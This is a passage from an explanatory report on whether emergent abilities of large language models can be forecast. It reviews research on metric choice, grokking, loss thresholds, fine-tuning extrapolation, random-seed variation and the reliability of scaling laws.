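The simplest objection is that people want correct answers, not nearly correct ones. In *Common arguments regarding emergent abilities*, Jason Wei gives the example of someone who asks a chatbot for 15 + 23. A reply of 37 may be better than −2.591, but any credit for it would be arbitrary, and it does not help someone who needs the sum. The CSET explainer also says that a model that can almost do a task is not much more useful than one that cannot do it at all.

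Schaeffer and colleagues treat the task and the metric as separate choices, and they recommend continuous metrics for forecasting. When exact match matters, they recommend a test set large enough to measure low scores. On this view, a developer would forecast p, the probability that the model gets each token right, then calculate the exact match score from it and put that score in the specification. The customer might still notice a sudden change from one release to the next.

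*Emergent abilities and grokking* (2023), a post by the computer scientist Boaz Barak on the blog Windows on Theory, compares a model to an athlete learning to clear a one-metre hurdle. The height of the athlete's jump grows gradually with training, while the chance of clearing the hurdle rises sharply. Someone who measures the height can anticipate success. But Barak does not think all emergent abilities are a mirage, because many real tasks require a long chain of correct steps, and researchers may not know how to break such a task into simpler, predictable parts before a model has solved it.

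The more damaging objection is that a smooth curve found afterwards is not a forecast. Tianshi Li of Northeastern University made this point in Quanta Magazine's *How Quickly Do Large Language Models Learn Unexpected Skills?*. The 2023 paper does not explain how to predict which metrics will improve abruptly, or when, so in her view the abilities are "still unpredictable". *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), a report from Google DeepMind, raises the possibility of hindsight bias, since researchers may identify the smooth metric only after seeing a jump on the natural one. This happened with GPT-3's arithmetic, where the jump was public by 2020 and the rescoring came three years later.

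Wei wrote that a smooth substitute metric would be very significant if researchers could use it to predict exact match, but that he had seen no substantial evidence that they could. In his experience, some behaviours were unpredictable even from models with half the compute.

Hu and colleagues' forecasts partly meet that challenge, for short extrapolations on tasks where the trend stays linear. Later researchers have looked for better substitute metrics. Schaeffer, Levi and colleagues (2025), in *Pretraining Scaling Laws for Generative Evaluations of Language Models*, related the share of mathematics problems a model solves to the probability it assigns to a reference solution. Patel, Reddy and colleagues (2026), in *Forecasting Downstream Performance of LLMs With Proxy Metrics*, ran models over expert-written solutions and recorded, for instance, how often the expert's next token was among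 the model's top five predictions. A model that cannot yet solve a problem may still predict the crucial steps when it is given the expert's solution up to that point.

Patel and colleagues' results also show that choosing a substitute metric is itself difficult. They built 80 such metrics to rank 18 models on six difficult benchmarks. Even the best single metric, chosen using the true scores, had a rank correlation with those scores of between 0.43 and 0.81, depending on the benchmark. No single metric worked best on every benchmark. Combinations of metrics did considerably better, including on benchmarks held back from the selection, but the researchers had to learn those combinations from other benchmarks where they already knew the scores.

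All of these methods also need a known task and a way to recognise success. Edit distance and the Brier score require the correct answer, PassUntil requires an automatic check, and Patel and colleagues' method requires full solutions. These requirements are reasonable for arithmetic but much harder to meet for the capabilities that most worry governments. The CSET explainer describes a RAND Corporation experiment in which groups of researchers, some with a language model and some without, spent hundreds of hours devising and scoring plans for biological weapons. The model did not seem to help. There may be a smooth metric that forecasts the scale at which a future model would help, but developing it would not be straightforward. The explainer adds that researchers cannot predict a capability they did not think to measure.

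Supporters of smoother metrics can fairly reply that exact match has the same limitation, since it too needs a task and an answer.

Some critics also dispute the facts. Alex Tamkin, a researcher at Anthropic, told Quanta that jumps remain in the literature even under continuous metrics, and *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (Du, Zeng and colleagues, 2024) reports one on MMLU. *Understanding AI from the Inside* concludes that the choice of metric explains some of the reported jumps but not all of them. The 2023 paper says something close to this in its limitations, although its title suggests a much stronger claim.

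### Why multiple-choice scores stay hard to predict

Neither remedy works well on multiple-choice tests. PassUntil is unsuitable because a model that guesses among four options is right a quarter of the time, which hides small differences in skill. The Brier score removed LaMDA's jumps, but a later paper with the same lead author found that it does not make scores predictable.

Schaeffer, Schoelkopf and colleagues (2024), in *Why Has Predicting Downstream Capabilities of Frontier AI Models with Scale Remained Elusive?*, ran five public model families on twelve multiple-choice benchmarks and followed each score through the stages of its calculation:

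1. The model assigns a log-probability to the text of the correct option, out of everything it could have written.
2. The tester converts this into an ordinary probability.
3. The tester divides it by the total probability on all the listed options, which gives the correct option's share.
4. The tester turns the shares into a Brier score, or into accuracy, which is 1 if the correct option has the largest share and 0 otherwise.

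At each stage, the researchers measured how closely the score on each question tracked training compute across the models in a family. Their main example is ARC Challenge, a set of difficult school science questions. At the first stage, about 90% of the questions had a correlation with compute above 0.75. The second stage leaves the order of the models unchanged, so the rank correlations stayed the same. At the third stage, only 40% of the questions were above 0.75. Using the Brier score made little difference to that figure, and using accuracy lowered it further. The other benchmarks followed a similar pattern.

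Scores become harder to predict when the calculation includes the wrong options. Suppose that a small model gives the correct option a probability of 0.001 and the wrong options a combined 0.003. The correct option's share is 25%. A larger model might give the correct option 0.01 and the wrong ones 0.09. The correct option is now ten times more probable, but its share has dropped to 10% because the wrong options have become thirty times more probable as text.

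A model's score also depends on how it spreads probability among the wrong options. Schaeffer and colleagues imagine a four-option question where the model gives the correct option a probability of 0.4. If the other three get 0.2 each, the model answers correctly. If one of them gets 0.5 and the other two get 0.05 each, it answers wrongly. The Brier score, summed over all four options, is 0.48 in the first case and about 0.62 in the second. The probability on the correct option is the same in both cases, so a developer who forecast it perfectly would still not know which score to expect.

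These shifts do not cancel out over a large test. Whether a shift from one wrong option to another changes the result depends on how close each was to overtaking the correct answer on that question. A developer would therefore have to forecast the probability of every wrong option on every question, and then work out which option is most probable.

The two papers are compatible if sharpness and unpredictability are treated as separate properties. The Brier score can turn LaMDA's sudden rise into a gradual one because it removes the abrupt switch from wrong to right. But it still depends on the probabilities given to the wrong options, so it keeps most of the uncertainty they add. A developer who relied on the 2023 result alone might mistake a gradual curve for a predictable one.

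The 2024 paper suggests that a better method may be possible. Probabilities on correct and incorrect options tend to rise together as compute increases, so researchers may be able to fit a trend to each wrong option. But among models that gave the right answer the same probability, the probability on the wrong answers varied by several orders of magnitude, and the researchers did not test whether such trends could forecast the score of a larger model left out of the fit.

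## Training experiments and theories on why gains can be sudden

Rescoring can show whether a jump still appears under a different metric, but it can't show what changed in the model as its score rose. To study those changes, researchers have proposed theories of how models acquire skills and trained their own models, in some cases hundreds of copies of one design.

### Many small steps under a smooth curve

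Any theory has to account for why the loss falls smoothly while some skills seem to arrive all at once. In *The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling*, Michaud, Liu and colleagues (2023) proposed that models learn in indivisible pieces called quanta. A quantum might be a fact, a procedure or a basic skill such as continuing a numbered list, and a model either has it or lacks it. Some quanta are more useful because they help predict more text. Models learn the most useful quanta first, and a bigger model just learns more of the less useful ones.

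The mathematics needs one more assumption, that usefulness falls off as a power law. The quantum in position k on the list helps with a share of predictions proportional to k^−(α+1), where α is a positive constant. Suppose that a prediction has a loss of b when the model lacks the quantum it needs, and a when the model has it. The average loss of a model with the first n quanta is then approximately

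L(n) ≈ a + K × n^−α, with K = (b − a) / (α × ζ(α+1))

where ζ(α+1) is the constant that makes the shares add up to 1. If every quantum takes up the same number of parameters, n is proportional to model size, and the formula becomes an ordinary scaling law with a as its floor.

For a toy example, take α = 1, b = 1 and a = 0, and let each quantum take up a million parameters. Adding up the exact shares gives:

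| Parameters | Quanta learned | Loss | Has the 50th quantum? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 million | 1 | 0.392 | No |
| 10 million | 10 | 0.058 | No |
| 49 million | 49 | 0.0123 | No |
| 50 million | 50 | 0.0120 | Yes |
| 100 million | 100 | 0.0060 | Yes |

Going from 49 to 50 million parameters gives the model a whole new skill. But the skill helps with only about one prediction in 4,000, so the loss falls by 2%, and someone watching the loss would notice nothing unusual.

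Michaud and colleagues tested the idea on 500 artificial puzzles, built to have the structure the idea assumes. Each input named one puzzle and supplied 100 random bits, and the answer was whether the number of ones at three positions specific to that puzzle was odd or even. The most common puzzle appeared about 6,000 times as often as the rarest. As the researchers widened their small networks from 10 to 500 neurons, the average loss fell along a power law. But the loss on any single puzzle stayed flat and then dropped, and the networks solved the puzzles roughly in order from most to least common.

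The results were less clear-cut on real text. Michaud and colleagues measured the loss on individual tokens for Pythia models with 19 million to 6.4 billion parameters (not counting those that encode the vocabulary). On some tokens, the loss dropped at a single model size. On most, it fell at several sizes, and they interpret this as a sign that those tokens draw on several quanta. Benchmark curves could differ for the same reason. Performance would jump on a task that needs one quantum, or a few close together on the list, but improve gradually on a task whose quanta are spread along it.

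This is an attractive way to reconcile the two kinds of curve, but it is hard to refute because enough small quanta can approximate any smooth curve. Michaud and colleagues say discreteness is probably their riskiest assumption and concede that a smooth underlying process might be the simpler explanation. Their direct evidence from a language model is thin. They grouped 10,000 of the smallest model's correct predictions by the parameters they seemed to depend on, and many of the resulting clusters corresponded to a recognisable skill. The cluster sizes fell off with a slope of about −1.24, while the theory predicted −1.08, and the researchers put the uncertainty at 0.2 or more.

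Later researchers kept the idea but disputed parts of it. *Physics of Skill Learning* (2025) reports that the theory gives accurate exponents for model size but usually underestimates how fast the loss falls with training steps. *Neural Scaling Laws Rooted in the Data Distribution* (2024) derives the power law from the structure of the data instead of assuming it, but in its derivation networks learn many quanta gradually and in parallel, which weakens the link to sudden gains. *What do Language Models Learn and When?* (2026) criticises the theory for treating skills as independent, although they build on one another. *Neural Dynamics as the Composition of Quantized Units* (2026) surveys this work and reports that snapshots of language models show them learning component tasks before the tasks that combine them.

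To forecast a skill before training, a developer would need the theory's list of skills, which nobody has. The developer would estimate how often the skill helps to predict the training text, find its place on the list and read off the model size needed to learn it. Researchers look for quanta by examining a model that already exists, and *What do Language Models Learn and When?* notes that what they find often matches no skill a person would recognise.

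### Gradual change before a visible jump

Michaud and colleagues assume that a model gains each quantum suddenly, but they do not explain why. Studies of grokking examine a network's internal workings while it learns one skill. Grokking is a sudden improvement on new examples long after a network has mastered its training examples. The standard case is modular addition, in which numbers wrap around like the hours on a clock (with seven hours, 5 + 4 = 2). The network soon gets every training sum right but stays near chance on sums it has not seen. Many training steps later, its score on the unseen sums rises sharply.

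In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability* (2023), Nanda and co-authors worked out how the trained network adds. It represents the numbers as waves at a few key frequencies and combines them with trigonometric identities. This let them go back to earlier points in training, remove everything except the key frequencies and test how well the rest performed. They found that the network learned in three phases. It memorised the training sums, then built the general method alongside the memorised answers, and finally lost the memorised answers under weight decay, a training rule that shrinks parameters. The score on unseen sums jumped only during the last phase, when the general method was already in place.

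A tester who examined the network just before the jump would have reported that it could not do modular addition. The report would have been accurate about the network's answers, but no one could have told from it how close the network was to learning the skill.

Most language models do not learn this way, because developers seldom repeat the training text enough for a model to memorise it first. *Quiet Feature Learning in Algorithmic Tasks* (2025) describes a similar build-up in models that saw each example only once. These models scored low at first on both old and new examples, and gradually formed useful internal features before they suddenly mastered the task.

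These results show that a model's score can jump without a jump inside the model. But internal measures of progress have the same weakness for forecasting as smooth metrics found afterwards. *Understanding AI from the Inside* explains that researchers typically derive such a measure from the finished mechanism and then apply it to earlier snapshots of the model.

### Thresholds in the loss

In *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective*, Du and co-authors asked whether a language model's loss is a better guide to its capability than its size. They trained models with 1.5, 6 and 32 billion parameters on the same mixture of English and Chinese text, each on at least 2.5 trillion tokens. They saved a snapshot of each model about every 43 billion tokens and tested it on 12 benchmarks.

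When the researchers plotted scores against loss, the points from all three models fell on the same curves. A small model trained for a long time scored about the same as a large one trained briefly if their losses were equal. The pattern also held for 28 smaller models that they trained separately on 33 billion to 500 billion tokens.

On eight of the benchmarks, scores improved from the start as the loss fell. On the other four, every model stayed at chance until its loss reached about 2.2. These were MMLU, a similar set of Chinese exam questions called C-Eval, and a set of school mathematics problems called GSM8K, in English and in Chinese. Du and colleagues describe such a task with a piecewise formula:

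- score(L) = f(L) if L < η
- score(L) = 0 if L ≥ η

Here L is the loss, η is the threshold, a score of 0 means chance, and f is a function that rises as the loss falls. Since loss depends on model size, a threshold in loss implies a threshold in size. In a hypothetical example where L = 1.7 + (1/N)^0.3, N is the size in billions of parameters, and η is 2.2, models with 5, 10 and 20 billion parameters have losses of 2.32, 2.20 and 2.11. The loss falls steadily, but the smallest model scores at chance, the middle one is at the threshold, and only the largest shows the skill.

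Du and colleagues also rescored MMLU and C-Eval with continuous metrics, to check whether all-or-nothing scoring had created the threshold. The probability of the correct option stayed flat and then rose at the same loss as accuracy did. The Brier score improved earlier, but no model beat 0.75 before reaching the threshold. A model with no knowledge would get that score by giving each of four options a probability of 25%. A model can approach 0.75 just by becoming less confident in its wrong answers, so the early improvement was not evidence of knowledge.

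This is a strong reply to the argument that metrics alone create the jumps, but it supports a more modest claim than the word "emergent" suggests, because scores on these four benchmarks climbed gradually once loss fell below the threshold. The bend in the curves is still enough to make extrapolation fail. A forecaster who had only models with a loss above 2.2 would predict that scores would stay at chance indefinitely.

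Developers also cannot assume that the 2.2 threshold applies to other model families, because loss depends on the training text and on how the developer splits it into tokens. The researchers do not know why four such different tests share a threshold, but they suggest that these tests are harder than the other eight.

### Extrapolating from fine-tuned models

Du and colleagues located the threshold by observing models that crossed it, while Snell, Wallace and colleagues (2024), in *Predicting Emergent Capabilities by Finetuning*, tried to locate it using models that had not yet done so. They had noticed that a fine-tuned model's score began to rise at a higher loss than a prompted model's, so weaker models could do the task. Fine-tuning on more examples moved the threshold further.

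They took snapshots from the training of a model with 3 billion parameters, part of a public family called OpenLLaMA. They then fine-tuned the snapshots on different amounts of task data and plotted each score against the snapshot's original loss. For a given amount of data, the points followed a bent line:

score = A × max(E − L, 0) + B

where B is the floor, A is the slope and E is the loss at which the score begins to rise. To describe how E moves with the number of fine-tuning examples, D, they used

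E(D) = k × (log D)^γ + C

where k, γ and C are constants fitted to the data. The last step is to set D to the number of examples in an ordinary prompt. In effect, this treats the prompt as a tiny fine-tuning set, and it gives a forecast for a model that nobody has fine-tuned at all.

Snell and colleagues compared their forecasts with the results of OpenLLaMA models with 7 and 13 billion parameters. On all four benchmarks, the forecast fell within 0.1 of the true threshold, in the same units of loss as before (nats). By leaving out their more capable snapshots, they also measured how far ahead the method worked:

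| Benchmark | What it tests | Compute at the threshold, relative to the best model used for the forecast |
|---|---|---|
| MMLU | Exam questions in 57 subjects | 4.3× |
| GSM8K | School mathematics problems | 3.9× |
| CoLA | Whether a sentence is grammatical | 2.3× |
| CommonsenseQA | Everyday knowledge | 1.9× |

An error of 0.1 in loss can mean a large error in compute. Under the scaling law that Kaplan and colleagues published in 2020, lowering the loss from 2.0 to 1.9 takes nearly three times as much compute. A forecast that barely counted as a success could therefore be off by a factor of compute close to the largest over which the method can forecast. Many of the errors were much smaller, but the method was not fully consistent. On GSM8K, one forecast narrowly failed although another that used weaker models had succeeded, which Snell and colleagues attributed to noise.

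Snell and colleagues also tried a harder case, a set of programming problems called APPS. Meta's LLaMA 2 models, with 7, 13 and 70 billion parameters, each solved less than 0.2% of the problems on the first try. They forecast that a LLaMA 2 model would start to succeed at about 325 billion parameters, with a range of 250 to 500 billion, but they had no larger LLaMA 2 model to check this with.

The method is limited mainly by its need for task data. The most informative fine-tuning sets often held a few hundred examples, which are easy to find for exam questions. To forecast a dangerous skill, a developer would have to collect examples of that skill and train models on them. Tasks that combine many skills, such as working as an agent, may also respond less well to this sort of fine-tuning. *Predicting LLM Reasoning Performance with Small Proxy Model* (Koh, Suk and colleagues, 2025) had a similar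 data requirement. It used models with up to 1 billion parameters to predict the reasoning scores of models with up to 32 billion, but its measure relied on worked solutions from a leading model, so some model already had to be able to do the task.

Nobody knows why fine-tuning moves the threshold. It may speed up a change that more pretraining would have brought about, or it may bring out a skill the weak model already had. In the second case, the low score came from a failure to elicit the skill, and a specification that listed the skill as absent would have been wrong.

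### The same recipe with different random seeds

Loss thresholds and fine-tuning forecasts both depend on the assumption that models with the same loss will behave alike. In *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2026) tested how similarly models behave when only the random seed differs. They trained each model many times and examined the full distribution of results instead of a single run or an average.

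Their most thorough experiment trained small models to add numbers of up to 35 digits, then tested them on longer, 40-digit numbers. The researchers trained 200 models of each size, varying either the number of layers or the number of attention heads, the components that select which earlier tokens to use. At many sizes, some models learned to add the longer numbers, others largely failed, and few scored in between.

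As the models grew, the most common score jumped from low to high. The average score rose much more gradually, and so did the share of runs that succeeded, which Zhao and colleagues defined as getting more than 20% of the sums right. A graph with one run per model size can therefore show a jump even where the chance of success is rising smoothly.

Suppose, for example, that the chance of learning a skill is 10%, 30%, 60% and 90% at four successive model sizes, and that a developer trains one model of each size. About one time in three, only the two larger models will learn the skill, which looks like a threshold at the third size. About one time in four, a larger model will fail to learn the skill even though a smaller one did.

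Zhao and colleagues saw such a reversal in a second task, counting from one number to another. They trained 250 models of each size on sequences of up to 30 numbers and tested them on sequences of 60. As they widened the models, the average score fell and then recovered. But the average among successful runs rose throughout, so the score dipped because fewer models learned the skill, not because those that learned it performed worse. This is one possible explanation for the U-shaped curves that researchers have found in large language models.

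To study larger models without training each one from scratch, the researchers used Qwen2.5, a public family of language models. They took the version with 500 million parameters, reset the weights in its last attention layer and output layer to random values, and resumed training on news text mixed with MMLU questions. They did this 80 times for each mixture.

| Share of MMLU questions in the mixture | Scores on the MMLU test across 80 runs |
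|---|---|
| 5% | Mostly near 0% |
| 10% | Two clusters, one near 0% and one at 25% or more |
| More than 20% | All around 25% or more |

Guessing scores 25%, so a score near zero means the model was not answering in the required form. With the 10% mixture, the 1.5-billion-parameter version scored around or above 25% in every run.

The two clusters at 10% remained when the researchers measured loss on the test answers instead of accuracy. If the scores formed a single group, the probability of such a clear split would be below 1 in 1,000, according to a statistical test. Loss on the pretraining text, by contrast, formed one smooth peak across the runs. This suggests that two runs can have similar pretraining loss, the quantity developers forecast best, and still differ in whether they can take the test, at least near the point where the skill first appears.

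The Qwen experiment has clear limits as evidence about new models. Resetting two layers differs from training from scratch, and the clusters differed largely in whether the models had relearned the answer format. The models also did not recover all the knowledge the original Qwen had shown on MMLU. But a similar split appeared in the addition experiment, where the researchers trained every model from scratch. Those clusters remained when the researchers used a continuous score based on the loss for the worst-predicted digit in each answer.

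These findings complicate both sides of the dispute over emergence. Schaeffer and colleagues had argued that smoother metrics turn many jumps into gradual curves, but in these experiments the clusters remained under continuous metrics, which also revealed some that accuracy had hidden. Wei and colleagues had listed the model size at which each ability first appeared, as if that size depended only on the ability. In the addition experiment, some runs succeeded once the model had three layers or two attention heads, well below the size at which most runs succeeded. There seems to be a minimum size, but a graph with one run at each size will probably place it too high. A developer who relies on such a graph to conclude that a smaller model lacks a skill could be wrong because of an unlucky seed in the original experiment.

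### Why one skill arrives suddenly

*Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns* (Baherwani, Chen and colleagues, 2026) found the same randomness in ordinary pretraining runs. The study used Pythia models with 14 million to 410 million parameters, which are available in ten runs with different seeds at each size. One task was to continue a sequence of tokens that had appeared earlier in the text. Some of the smallest models never learned it, while all ten runs did at 160 million and at 410 million parameters. Larger models also tended to learn it earlier, though the timing varied between runs.

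In the runs that Baherwani and colleagues plotted, the probability of the correct token stayed very low and then jumped between one saved snapshot and the next. Probability is a continuous metric, so all-or-nothing scoring cannot be the cause. They traced the change to the attention heads, which began to focus on the relevant earlier tokens at the same moment. To test this, they copied the attention patterns of up to 16 heads from the later snapshot into the earlier one, which alone restored most of the missing performance.

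They then built an artificial task to find out why such patterns are hard to learn. Each output depended on whether three particular bits out of 16 contained an odd or even number of ones. A model that has found two of the three bits can still do no better than guess, so its loss stays flat until it finds all three. When the researchers nudged the attention heads toward the right bits, the plateau disappeared and the models learned smoothly and almost at once. On a related task, longer inputs lengthened the plateau, and with the longest inputs the models made no progress within 10,000 steps.

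This supplies a reason, missing from Michaud and colleagues' theory, why a model might gain a single quantum suddenly. It is a good explanation for copying and similar skills. Baherwani and colleagues note that all their language models had fewer than a billion parameters and that the skills were elementary. It is an open question whether writing software or planning an experiment depends on a comparable search.

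Other studies of repeated runs found less variation. *PolyPythias* (2025), which introduced 45 of the 50 Pythia runs, describes training as highly consistent across seeds, apart from a few outliers. *Synthetic Pre-pretraining Survives Scale, but Not as a Grammatical Prior* (2026) reports average benchmark scores of 54.3, 54.0 and 54.5 for three runs of a model with 3 billion parameters. Scores on a grammar test varied more, by 1.6 points. *Convergence and Divergence of Language Models under Different Random Seeds* (Fehlauer, Mahowald and Pimentel, 2025) compared the probabilities that different runs assigned to the next token. Runs of larger models grew more alike again late in training, while runs of small models never did. Runs also agreed less reliably on rare words than on common ones.

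Results that show little variation between training runs are compatible with results in which runs fall into clusters. An average over many benchmarks can barely change even when one skill is present in some runs and absent in others, just as the overall loss can fail to reveal a single quantum. The variation should be greatest for skills that are rare in the training text or only just within a model's reach, which are the skills developers would most like to forecast. Nobody has tested this by training a leading model dozens of times, because of the cost.

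### Testing the run that ships

The maker of an ordinary product tests a few units to draw conclusions about the rest of the production line, but a model developer can train once and copy the result. Customers who use the same version therefore get the same parameters. Variation between seeds limits what the developer can conclude from other training runs, including trial runs and earlier runs of the same recipe, but it does not make one customer's copy more capable than another's.

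Reusing the seed may not solve the problem. *Why are LLMs' abilities emergent?* (Havlík, 2025) cites an experiment by Summers and Dinneen in which changing one parameter's starting value by about one part in ten billion could have the same effect as choosing every starting value afresh. Tiny rounding differences between chips can also change how a model behaves. A developer that retrains a model from scratch, even with the same data and settings, should test the result as a new product.

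A developer can find out which outcome a training run produced by testing the finished model, provided the test can distinguish the outcomes. In a third experiment, Zhao and colleagues trained small models to turn English statements into questions by moving a verb to the front. The training examples fitted two rules, to move the main verb or to move whichever verb came first. For "The dog who doesn't bark does swim", only the main-verb rule gives the correct "Does the dog who doesn't bark swim?" With six layers, most of the 80 runs learned the correct rule and scored close to 100% on sentences of this kind, while some learned the other rule and scored close to zero. Both kinds of model would have scored about 100% on ordinary sentences, where the two rules give the same answer, so a test using only those sentences could not have distinguished them.

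A developer can also monitor the model it plans to release while it trains. In *Capability Emergence Can Be Forecast*, Howe trained 30 tiny language models that differed only in their seeds. The models learned to copy repeated patterns between 5,650 and 7,400 steps into training. Howe used attention to the previous token, the precursor already seen in Pythia, to make a separate forecast for each run, typically 975 steps ahead. The best rule based on training loss gave about 50 steps of warning.

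Howe then designed an artificial language in which attention to the previous token was useful for a reason other than copying. He trained ten models that had no way to learn copying, and the alarm went off in all ten. The false alarms disappeared when Howe also required early progress on the copying task itself. Howe could add this requirement because researchers already knew how small models copy patterns, but nobody has identified the mechanism for most of the skills that a buyer or regulator might ask about.

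## Forecasts made before the larger model was tested

Howe's alarm could only go off once a model was in training. A developer deciding whether to pay for a large model needs a forecast before training starts, and can base it only on smaller models. Researchers have reported many accurate forecasts from smaller models, but in most cases the large model already existed. They trained models of several sizes, set the largest aside, fitted a curve to the rest and compared its prediction with the largest model's actual result. This is a fair test of a formula, but it is easier than a real forecast because the researchers can choose the formula, the benchmarks and the exclusions after seeing the scores.

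### The GPT-4 forecasts

OpenAI's GPT-4 technical report (2023) describes the best-known forecasts made before a larger model was tested. OpenAI predicted GPT-4's final loss shortly after the main training run began, without using partial results from that run. It fitted a power law with a floor to the losses of models trained with at most 1/10,000 of GPT-4's compute, measuring loss on internal code kept out of the training data. GPT-4's final loss was close to the predicted value.

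The other forecast was for HumanEval, a set of short programming problems that testers score by running the model's code. As Krajewski, Shidani and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting the Scaling Properties of Downstream Metrics in Large Language Model Training*, describe it, OpenAI extrapolated the average logarithm of the pass rate from models with 1,000 times less compute. The pass rate is the share of a model's attempts at a problem that work, and the fitted formula was

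−average of log(pass rate) = A × C^−α

where C is the training compute and A and α are constants. If α were 0.1, a thousandfold increase in compute would halve the left-hand side, and a typical pass rate of 1% would become 10%.

OpenAI could use only problems that its small models solved at least occasionally, because a pass rate of zero has no logarithm. It left out the 15 hardest problems and divided the others into six groups by difficulty. The forecasts were accurate for most of the groups, although GPT-4 did worse than predicted on the easiest one. The forecasts did not cover the problems that every small model fails, which are the ones where an emergent capability would show up.

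OpenAI also reported that GPT-4 reversed a downward trend on Hindsight Neglect, a task in which a model must judge whether taking a bet was a good decision given the odds, regardless of the outcome. The task came from the contest for tasks on which larger models do worse, and OpenAI's earlier models had followed that pattern. GPT-4's improvement gave the task the same U-shaped curve as most of the other tasks.

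### How many tasks follow a predictable curve

In *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*, Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025) re-examined 46 tasks from an earlier study led by Samir Gadre to find out how common orderly curves like HumanEval's are. They plotted scores against validation loss, the loss on a chosen body of text outside the training data. They called a task predictable if its scores closely followed a simple curve, y = a × e^(c·x) + b, where y is the score, x is the validation loss, and a, b and c are fitted constants.

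Only 18 of the 46 tasks, or 39%, met this standard. On the others, scores fell as the models improved (inverse scaling), changed direction (nonmonotonic), scattered widely around a trend (noisy), showed no trend at all, or stayed flat and then rose steeply (breakthrough). The debate about emergence concerns the breakthrough pattern, but any of the five could mislead a forecaster.

The 39% figure describes how well a curve fits existing results, so it is not the success rate of a forecasting method. A score that has followed the curve so far may still depart from it at the next model size. A more flexible formula might have fit some of the irregular tasks. All 46 tasks come from one set of experiments, although the benchmarks and training data were standard.

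Lourie and co-authors found it more troubling that the pattern could change with the text used to measure loss. They compared models that Gadre's team had trained on C4, a large collection of web pages, with models trained on RedPajama, a mixture that also includes code. On HellaSwag, a test that asks for the most sensible ending to a short passage, both groups of models followed the same curve when they measured loss on C4. When they measured it on a collection of code in 100 programming languages, the C4 models seemed much better, reaching higher scores even where their loss was worse. On CoQA, a set of questions about a passage of text, the RedPajama models looked better when they measured loss on web pages, and the C4 models looked better when they measured it on code.

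The graphs in each pair plotted the same models and scores against different horizontal axes. RedPajama's models had probably learned to predict code without getting better at everyday passages. A developer who used loss on code to choose between the two collections could therefore pick the wrong one for HellaSwag or CoQA.

Details of the set-up mattered too. Two research groups had tested ten of the same tasks, and on three of them the trends looked different:

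- On CommonsenseQA, one group's scores rose and fell while the other's followed a clean curve. The groups had given the models different numbers of answer choices, among other differences.
- On BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions, one group's scores showed no trend, because its models covered too narrow a range of loss.
- On MMLU, scores rose in both cases, but with very different amounts of noise and differently shaped curves.

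Lourie and colleagues advise researchers to check for a scaling law in their own setup instead of relying on one found in another. They also acknowledge that better techniques may solve some of these problems, as they did for neural network training, which was once notoriously unreliable.

### More accurate predictions of held-out models

Krajewski and co-authors, who worked at Apple, dispute the view that task scores are too noisy to predict. They did 130 training runs, with models of up to 17 billion parameters and up to 350 billion tokens, and tested them on 12 popular benchmarks. Many earlier researchers had predicted scores in two stages, from compute to loss (or a similar measure) and then from that measure to the score, so that errors in the first stage carried over into the second. Krajewski and colleagues went directly from compute to the score Q:

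−log(Q) = A / C^α

This resembles OpenAI's HumanEval formula and the one behind PassUntil. For multiple-choice tests, they first rescaled the scores so that guessing counted as zero.

The formula can produce both slow and rapid growth. Suppose α is 0.2 and a model scores 2.6%. Four successive tenfold increases in compute raise the score to 10%, 23%, 40% and 56%. The gain gets larger for three steps and then starts to shrink, although α never changes. Someone who drew a straight line through the first two scores would forecast 17% for the next model, well below the 23% that the formula gives.

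To test the formula, the researchers fitted it to runs of up to 6 × 10²¹ FLOP and predicted runs with up to 6.7 times as much compute. The average error was about 2 percentage points. It varied considerably between benchmarks:

| Benchmark | What it tests | Average error (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| SciQ | School science questions | 0.5 |
| ARC Challenge | Harder school science questions | 0.7 |
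| LBPP | Programming problems | 1.5 |
| HumanEval | Programming problems | 1.7 |
| TriviaQA | Factual questions | 2.6 |
| HellaSwag | Sensible endings to a passage | 3.0 |
| GSM8K | School mathematics problems | 5.6 |

The error of 1.5 percentage points on LBPP was about 13% of the true score, because the models scored low. The largest error was on GSM8K, one of the four tests on which Du and co-authors had found a loss threshold.

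These results are better than the 39% figure would suggest, and the design explains part of the difference. Krajewski and colleagues kept the training recipe constant, while the earlier comparison included models trained on several kinds of text. They also chose the formula partly because their preliminary results had looked close to a straight line. When fitting it, they dropped every run that scored less than 5 points above chance, because such scores were noisy. Their method can therefore predict how quickly a skill will improve once small models show it, but it cannot predict the appearance of a skill that no small model has shown. OpenAI's forecast had the same limitation.

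### Testing a forecast on later models

New training methods can also make a forecast wrong, and a held-out model from the same experiment does not test for this. *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities* uses about 7,000 versions of publicly available models released between 2022 and 2026 to estimate the highest score that developers could reasonably expect from a given amount of pretraining compute after further training. For each of six benchmarks, it fits an S-shaped boundary, intended to lie above 98% of the models, to one period and checks it against models from the next.

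On four benchmarks of general reasoning and knowledge, the share of later models below the boundary stayed within 2 percentage points of the intended 98%. That margin is large because only 2% of models were meant to exceed the boundary, so a 2-point error could mean that twice as many did. The average error across all six benchmarks was 2.2 points, compared with 3.6 for a flat line that ignored compute.

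On difficult mathematics problems, the boundary kept rising, and newer models exceeded it more often than expected. The same happened to a lesser extent on a test of following instructions. Base models already scored close to the boundary on knowledge tests but far below it on mathematics, which suggests that training after pretraining adds much more to mathematical skill than to knowledge. Forecasts from pretraining compute are therefore least reliable where developers have been improving that later training.

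The developer of a freely downloadable model needs to know what other people could make it do with more training. The boundary gives an estimate of this, which an ordinary scaling law does not. But the researchers tested it only within the range of compute covered by earlier models, so how well it would work for the next, larger generation is largely unknown. They also warn that a new kind of recipe could raise the boundary.

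Other researchers have tried to measure more about each model than its average loss. Patel and colleagues tested combinations of substitute metrics on held-back benchmarks. The best combination had an average rank correlation of 0.81 with the models' true order, compared with 0.36 for loss on ordinary web text. They also used these metrics early in a training run to predict accuracy at 18 times as much compute, with about half the error of existing methods.

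Hu, Pan and colleagues (2026), in *Neural Neural Scaling Laws*, used a small neural network instead of a formula to predict scores. They trained it on records of how scores had changed during 144 training runs. Given the first 20% of a new run, the network predicted the rest with an average error of 1.99 percentage points across 66 tasks. The average error for a standard S-shaped curve was 3.56 points, even though the researchers supplied the true future loss for the curve. The network's uncertainty estimates were also about right, since the ranges meant to contain 80% of the results contained 77.6%.

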